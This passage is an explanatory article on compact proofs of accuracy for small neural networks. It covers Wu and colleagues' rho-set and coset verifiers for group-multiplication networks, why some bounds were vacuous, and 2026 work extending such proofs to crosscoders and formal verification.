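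Both teams' arguments also assume exact real numbers, while computers round to a limited number of digits. To account for rounding, one would have to bound its effect on the verifier's result and on the network's accuracy, and subtract both bounds from the guarantee. Gross and colleagues expect that existing techniques can do this, but they left it to future work.

Compact proofs are measured by the time it takes to check them, which excludes the time it takes to find them. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told the podcast host Daniel Filan that compact proofs are "quick to check, not proofs that are easy to find". Wu and colleagues therefore leave out the regressions and clustering that produce the interpretation string, and the time they spent studying the networks. Anyone who only wanted to know the accuracy of one small network would use brute force. The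 verifier's running time is useful as a measure of how much the explanation simplifies the network's behaviour.

### Margin against distance

Wu and colleagues built two verifiers, one for their own explanation and one for the coset account. Both follow the same strategy:

1. Use the interpretation string to construct an idealized model, which follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input pair, find a lower bound on the idealized model's margin, the amount by which the correct answer's score exceeds the best wrong answer's score.
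3. For each input pair, find an upper bound on the distance between the scores of the idealized model and those of the real network.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin exceeds the distance. Their share of all pairs is the guaranteed accuracy.

To see why this works, take an input pair x, y and a wrong answer z. The real network's preference for the right answer is

f_real(xy) − f_real(z) = [f_ideal(xy) − f_ideal(z)] − [f_ideal(xy) − f_real(xy)] − [f_real(z) − f_ideal(z)]

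The first bracket is at least as large as the idealized margin M. The second is the amount by which the real network scores the right answer lower than the idealized model does. The third is at most D, the largest error on any wrong answer. If L stands for D plus the second bracket, then

f_real(xy) − f_real(z) ≥ M − L

When M is greater than L, the right side is positive for every wrong z, so the real network must choose xy.

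Suppose, using invented numbers, that the idealized model scores the right answer 12 and the best wrong answer 4, a margin of 8. In the real network, the right answer's score is 2 lower and the wrong answers' scores differ from the idealized ones by at most 3, so L is 5. The right answer therefore scores 10 and every wrong answer at most 7, and the verifier certifies the pair. If the wrong answers' scores could differ by as much as 7, L would be 9, which exceeds the margin, and the verifier would not count the pair even if the network answered it correctly.

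### The ρ-set verifier

The string for the ρ-set verifier assigns each neuron an irrep, a ρ-set, a projection vector, the two vectors b and b′ from the ρ-set, and a strength. An automated version of the search described earlier produces this string. The search picks the irrep that best fits each neuron's left input weights and leaves the neuron unlabelled if no irrep explains at least 95% of their variance.

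The verifier first checks that the string describes ρ-set circuits. It confirms that the matrices of the irrep permute the vectors of each proposed ρ-set, that all the neurons in a circuit have the same projection vector, and that their strengths are equal. The appendix states this last check in terms of individual neurons, but the proof of bi-equivariance requires the stronger condition that every ordered pair of vectors has the same total strength. A missing pair has a strength of zero and would violate this condition. The verifier checks neurons for the sign irrep separately, because their circuit can work with two strengths, one for pairs with equal signs and one for pairs with opposite signs.

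If the string passes, the verifier constructs the idealized model by computing new left, right and output weights for every neuron from the circuit formula and setting the bias to the multiple of the sign that the sign circuit requires. These weights satisfy the description exactly, so the idealized model is bi-equivariant.

A bi-equivariant model has the same margin on all 14,400 input pairs, so the verifier runs the model only once, with the identity e as both inputs. The margin is the score of e minus the highest score of any other element.

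The distance takes more work, because the real network is only approximately bi-equivariant and its errors vary from one input pair to another. Computing every score in both models would cost as much as brute force. Wu and colleagues avoid this by splitting the error into three parts. Write u for a neuron's output weight for candidate z and h for its activity, the number that comes out of its ReLU. The error in the score of z is then

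Σ (u_real − u_ideal) × h_real + Σ u_ideal × (h_real − h_ideal) + (bias_real − bias_ideal)

with both sums running over the neurons. The first sum contains the errors in the output weights and the second the errors in the activities, which come from the input weights.

Each sum multiplies two lists of 128 numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. One list in each sum depends only on the candidate z and the other only on the inputs x and y, so the verifier can find the greatest length over all 120 candidates once and reuse it for every input pair. For each pair, it then needs only the lengths of the list of activities and the list of errors in them.

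The inequality is the step where this proof has to allow for the worst case. Suppose that two neurons both have an activity of 5 and that their output weights are off by +0.1 and −0.1. The errors cancel, but the lists of activities and weight errors have lengths √50 and √0.02, so the bound on the total error is their product, 1. With 128 neurons and errors in random directions, the actual error would typically be about an eleventh of the bound. Structureless errors are again the problem, although they have fewer stages at which to compound in a network with one hidden layer.

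The verifier also computes the exact error on the right answer, the second bracket in the inequality above. This takes one score per input pair. The term is negative when the real network scores the right answer higher than the idealized model does, which makes the pair easier to certify. Wu and colleagues omit the term from the lemma that turns the distance into an accuracy bound. As printed, the lemma is false. If the margin is 8 and the errors are 5 in favour of a wrong answer and 5 against the right one, the lemma would certify a pair that the network gets wrong. The descriptions of both verifiers include the term, so the mistake does not affect them.

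For a group of size |G| and a network with m neurons, brute force takes on the order of m|G|³ steps, because it adds up m contributions for each of |G| candidates on each of |G|² input pairs. With m = 128 and |G| = 120, that is about 221 million steps. The ρ-set verifier takes on the order of m|G|² steps, or about 1.8 million. About 15,000 of these are for the margin calculation, and most of the rest are for the distance calculation. These figures ignore constant factors, which matter for a group this small, and the measured speed-up was about threefold rather than the 120-fold that the step counts suggest. Wu and colleagues also give a version of the distance bound that takes only m|G| steps, but it is looser because it doesn't treat each input pair separately.

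### The coset verifier

Wu and colleagues also wrote a verifier for the coset account so they could compare it with their own explanation. This verifier's string assigns each neuron a subgroup H and a group element g, which together determine the conjugate subgroup gHg⁻¹ and the coset that the two subgroups share. For each neuron, they chose the largest subgroup for which the variance of the neuron's weights within cosets was less than 1% of the weights' overall variance.

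To build its idealized model, the verifier replaces each left input weight with the average over a right coset of H, and each right input weight with the average over a left coset of gHg⁻¹. It also gives all candidates outside the shared coset the same output weight, which is another average. Candidates inside the coset keep their own output weights, except that the verifier lowers any weight above that average to the average. This enforces the condition that a neuron's output weights should be no higher for candidates inside its coset than for those outside.

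Coset concentration saves some work because the verifier needs to check only one element per coset. If H has five cosets, a neuron's input can take only 25 values instead of 14,400. But the coset account does not specify those values, so the idealized model need not be bi-equivariant, and the verifier cannot determine its margin from one run.

The verifier has to make a pessimistic assumption instead. For each coset, it adds up the activities of the assigned neurons and finds the smallest total over all inputs whose product lies outside the coset. It then computes the margin as if every coset's total were at its minimum at once, even if no single input makes that happen. In the earlier worked example, a neuron and its sign-reversed partner had a combined activity between 2 and 8 for such products, and the verifier would count only 2. Without its partner, the neuron is inactive for half of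 these inputs, so the verifier would count 0. The verifier can't infer from the coset account that other neurons make up for the inactive one, as they do in a ρ-set circuit.

The coset verifier's final count is also stricter. The ρ-set verifier checks each input pair separately. According to the appendix, the coset verifier compares the margin for each product with the largest distance among the 120 input pairs that give that product, so one pair whose distance is too large disqualifies the other 119.

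The verifier is too lenient in one respect. Its soundness argument relies on a neuron's two inputs cancelling exactly whenever the product lies in the neuron's coset, but averaging does not guarantee this. Any small positive activity left over could make the true idealized margin lower than the computed one. This did not affect the results, because the coset verifier never certified a useful level of accuracy.

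Another difficulty was that the coset account's idealized model has no bias, so the difference between the highest and lowest values of the real network's bias would add to the distance for every input pair. To test the coset account more fairly, Wu and colleagues also trained networks without a bias. These were much like the others, except that their output weights included the missing bias. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be why removing the bias did not help.

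## What the guarantees showed and where they failed

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S_5, each with 128 hidden neurons, and applied brute force and both verifiers to each. The networks started from different random weights but shared a training set of 40% of the 14,400 input pairs. Brute force took an average of 2.20 seconds per network and gave an average accuracy of 100%. The ρ-set verifier took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. The coset verifier guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network.

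The ρ-set bounds averaged 50.4%, but about half were close to 100% and about half were 0%. For 45 networks, the bound was at least 95%. A bound of 0% means the verifier could not certify a single input pair. Such a bound is vacuous because it holds for any network, and the networks that received it still answered almost every input correctly.

Bi-equivariance helps explain the split. The idealized model has the same margin on every input pair, so the verifier compares 14,400 distances with that margin. If the distances are fairly similar, either nearly all pairs pass or nearly none do.

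The measured speed-up was 2.9-fold, although the step counts differ by a factor of 120, the size of the group. Wu and colleagues timed the programs on a laptop processor, which can do the brute-force run's few hundred million operations in well under a second, so overheads such as moving data probably account for much of both times. The speed-up should be greater for larger groups, since the step counts for S_6 differ by a factor of 720.

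In the same 0.75 seconds, brute force could check about 34% of the input pairs and so guarantee an accuracy of about 34%. The ρ-set verifier's average bound is higher, and its bounds for the 45 best networks are much higher. For a network with a bound of 0%, brute force would have proved more.

### Diagnosing a failed bound

The vacuous bounds sent Wu and colleagues back to the weights, where they found two faults.

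In some networks, the projection vector a varies between neurons, so the circuit is not bi-equivariant. The variance of these vectors divided by their average squared length measures how much they differ, and is zero if they all agree. Networks whose vectors varied more tended to have a higher loss and larger weights. Training penalizes both, so Wu and colleagues suggest that these networks settled in a poor local minimum, where no small change to the weights brings an improvement. The vectors in each network lie in a two-dimensional plane, so the variation is not arbitrary, but Wu and colleagues do not fully understand these networks.

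In other networks, some pairs of vectors (b, b′) are missing. Adding up the strengths of the neurons assigned to each ordered pair in a ρ-set reveals these gaps. The gaps also break the bi-equivariance.

Of the 100 networks, 45 had at least one of these faults. The other 55 had an average bound of 91.7%. Since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%, they account for the entire overall average, and the faulty networks contributed practically nothing. All 45 networks with bounds of at least 95% were therefore among the 55 without a fault. The other ten fault-free networks had lower bounds, averaging between 54% and 77%.

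For those ten, the clustering may have produced a poor interpretation string, or the worst-case inequality may have overestimated the errors. Because the verifier is sound, further reruns of the clustering could only have improved the results.

The 91.7% figure shows how well the proof works when its premises hold. Wu and colleagues identified the two faults by inspecting networks whose bounds had failed, and both faults violate conditions that the verifier checks, so a network with either one was almost certain to get 0%. For a newly trained network, 50.4% is a better guide to what to expect.

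A separate experiment supports the explanation for the 55 networks. When Wu and colleagues replaced all the weights in each of these networks with the idealized ones, the loss fell. The parts of the weights that the explanation leaves out therefore seem to be noise that makes these networks slightly worse.

### Missing pairs and approximate integrals

Networks with missing pairs still multiply correctly, and the ρ-set account does not explain how. Wu and colleagues speculate that the sum over the remaining pairs approximates an integral, an idea they took from *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which Gross also co-wrote.

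Yip and colleagues studied small transformers that add two numbers, x and y, modulo 59. Each neuron responds to a number with a wave of one main frequency k (a multiple of 2π/59) and its own phase φ. Adding the responses to the two inputs gives

cos(kx + φ) + cos(ky + φ) = 2 cos(k(x − y)/2) · cos(k(x + y)/2 + φ)

The neuron's output weight for candidate z follows another wave, cos(kz + 2φ), with twice the phase. The phases of the neurons are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons' contributions approximates an integral over all phases. Leaving out the factor that depends on x − y, this integral is

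∫ ReLU[cos(k(x + y)/2 + φ)] · cos(kz + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(x + y − z))

with φ running from −π to π. The result is largest when z = x + y modulo 59.

The derivation begins with the substitution u = k(x + y)/2 + φ. The ReLU then contains only cos u, and the output wave becomes cos(2u − k(x + y − z)). Since u still runs once around the circle, the inputs matter only through x + y − z. Expanding the output wave gives cos(k(x + y − z)) times the integral of ReLU[cos u] · cos 2u, which is 2/3, plus a sine term that cancels by symmetry. The omitted factor scales all 59 scores equally. It is close to zero for some inputs, which is one reason the network needs several frequencies.

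The ρ-set circuit relies on the same kind of substitution. The group permutes a finite set of vectors, so the sum over all pairs stays exactly the same. In modular addition, the substitution shifts the phases around a circle. This leaves the circle unchanged but moves a finite set of phases to slightly different positions, so the sum varies a little with the input. A group circuit with missing pairs could work similarly if its pairs are spread evenly enough.

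In the main network that Yip and colleagues examined, the sum differed from the integral by only 3–5%. They also derived an upper bound on this error, which can be computed in time proportional to the number of neurons plus the number of candidates. The bound relies on the slope of the curve being integrated never exceeding 2, which limits how far the curve can move from its value at each neuron's phase. The bound was 48–70%, depending on the frequency. This is non-vacuous because it is below 100%, but it is more than ten times the actual error. Of 151 networks, 100 had neurons whose input and output frequencies always matched. In these, the actual error was below 10% for 82% of the combinations of network and frequency, and the median bound for those combinations was 40%.

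Even if the conjecture about missing pairs is correct, it does not yet provide a way to improve the vacuous bounds. Yip and colleagues bounded the error of an integral, but a guarantee of accuracy would require the margin to exceed that error as well as the other deviations. A guarantee for the S_5 networks would also require a version of the error bound for double sums over pairs of vectors.

### Other groups and other measures

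Wu and colleagues also tried the ρ-set verifier on S_4 and A_5.

| Group | Elements | Hidden neurons | Share of pairs used in training | Networks with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S_5 | 120 | 128 | 40% | 45% |
| S_4 | 24 | 64 | 80% | 48% |
| A_5 | 60 | 256 | 40% | 78% |

Some networks in both new groups received non-vacuous bounds, but missing pairs were much more common than in S_5. Wu and colleagues found that pairs tend to be missing when the ρ-sets are large compared with the group. The icosahedron extracted from an A_5 network has 12 corners, so a complete circuit needs 144 neurons. They gave the A_5 networks 256 neurons and a smaller weight decay to try to reduce the number of missing pairs, but neither change had a significant effect, so a shortage of neurons is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

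All the irreps of the three groups can be written with real numbers. Other irreps are either complex or quaternionic, and Wu and colleagues explored these only briefly. They rewrote the matrices with real entries, which doubles their size, and found that the neurons' coefficient matrices had rank two for complex irreps and rank four for quaternionic ones, instead of rank one. They suspect that in the complex case the networks use a ρ-set circuit with complex vectors and take the real part.

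The method also failed to give useful bounds on loss. Let C be the certified margin, meaning the idealized model's margin minus the distance. For S_5, the loss on an input pair is then at most

log(1 + 119 e^(−C))

A guarantee of accuracy only requires C to be positive, but a C just above zero gives a loss bound of 4.79, the same as the loss from uniform guessing. With C = 5, the bound is 0.59. C would have to be about 18 for the bound to match the loss of about 0.000002 that Stander and colleagues measured in their S_5 networks. Wu and colleagues also tried computing the idealized model's loss in one run and bounding how much the real network's loss could differ from it. Neither technique worked, as they had partly expected, because they had designed their bounds for accuracy.

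### Whether the coset comparison was fair

A tight bound that takes little compute to check is strong evidence for an explanation, because the verifier can reach it only if the structure in the explanation accounts for most of what the network does. A vacuous bound is much weaker evidence against an explanation, because the verifier may be a poor translation of it. The coset explanation was informal, so Wu and colleagues had to make choices it did not specify when they turned it into a program. They concede that some of their pessimistic assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. They also wrote the verifiers for both explanations, and they knew their own explanation best.

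Some of these choices probably did not cause the failure. The coset verifier ignores the bias, but it also gave 0% for networks without a bias. It assumes that a neuron's output weights are equal for all candidates outside the neuron's coset. This holds exactly in an ideal circuit built on the five-vector set for S_5. Both verifiers bound distances with the same inequality, and the ρ-set verifier got good results.

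The treatment of margins is a more likely cause. The coset verifier calculates them as if the neurons for every coset were at their least active at the same time. The resulting margins were above zero but much smaller than the distances. A better verifier could work out which levels of activity occur together. These depend on the values that the weights take on each coset, which the coset account does not describe. The verifier would have to either check the combinations one by one, which would take about as much computation as brute force, or use a pattern in the values that makes this unnecessary. The shared projection vector is such a pattern, and a coset verifier that relied on it would in effect be a ρ-set verifier.

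The comparison therefore holds only in a limited form. For about half of the networks, the ρ-set account contains enough information for a proof that gives a tight bound with little compute, and no one has shown this for the coset account. The coset account could still be true, since all the networks Wu and colleagues examined show both coset concentration and irrep sparsity, including those the ρ-set account doesn't explain. These older descriptions apply to more networks, but they explain less of each one.

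Running the coset verifier's idealized model on all inputs, without trying to prove anything, could help locate the problem. If the model multiplied accurately, the fault would lie in the bounds, and if not, the coset averages would be missing something the network needs.

Jaburi and Kola Ayonrinde later compared compact proofs with three other approaches to interpretability in *Evaluating Explanations*, using criteria from the philosophy of science such as simplicity, accuracy and the ability to unify different phenomena. They considered compact proofs promising because the method tests accuracy and simplicity together, and because an explanation generally has to describe a causal mechanism to yield a non-vacuous bound. These ratings are their own judgement, and one of them helped to develop the method. They also describe finding informative bounds for much larger models as an open problem.

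### Towards larger models

Gross told Filan in 2025 that the biggest problems in scaling up the proofs involve randomness. Some of the noise in a network does nothing, and researchers might be able to train networks to suppress it. Other noise comes from circuits that are useful elsewhere in the network, so researchers cannot remove it and have to find a way to prove, with little computation, that it is harmless.

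Another obstacle is the handwork that each proof requires. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, which Gross and others published in June 2026, outlines how to avoid it. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that describes a model's activity at many layers with a single list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The proof uses these features to reconstruct the activity in the last layer and calculates the loss that this reconstruction implies. It then bounds the reconstruction error layer by layer:

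error after a layer ≤ K × error before the layer + new error

where K is the most that the layer can amplify a difference in its input. To estimate the new error cheaply, the proof treats each feature as if it passed through the layer alone. Part of the new error then comes from interactions between features.

The team tested this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. With a standard crosscoder, the strongest feature at a neuron supplied on average only 30% of the combined strength of all the features there. Penalizing interactions during training raised this share to 80% but also increased the reconstruction error by 20%. The resulting bounds are non-vacuous only within single MLP layers, the parts of the model that consist of ordinary neurons. The procedure removes much of the manual work in principle, but the errors are still too large for a useful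 guarantee about the whole model, and the team has worked out an explicit interaction measure only for the MLP layers.

Two other papers from 2026 seek a different kind of guarantee, using general-purpose programs to prove facts about a network over a continuous range of inputs. Such a range contains infinitely many inputs, so checking each one is impossible and the proofs do not measure how much computation an explanation saves. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched small image classifiers for circuits, subsets of a network's parts that closely reproduce its output. On a standard set of small photographs, finding a certified circuit took an average of 2,971 seconds, compared with 0.23 seconds for a search that tested only sample inputs. All the certified circuits stayed within the permitted error over the whole range, compared with only 46.5% of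 those found by sampling.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied similar programs to sparse autoencoders, which describe one layer of a language model as a crosscoder describes many. They bounded how far the description could deviate from the layer's real activity over a range meant to cover rewordings of a sentence. For one layer of the language model GPT-2, retraining the autoencoder with verification in mind cut this bound by about 90%. The guarantee would extend to the whole model only if each layer's possible outputs fit within the range of inputs certified for the next. In GPT-2's layer 6, the certified range is still about five times too small. The crosscoder proofs also fail when they have to carry errors from one layer to the next.
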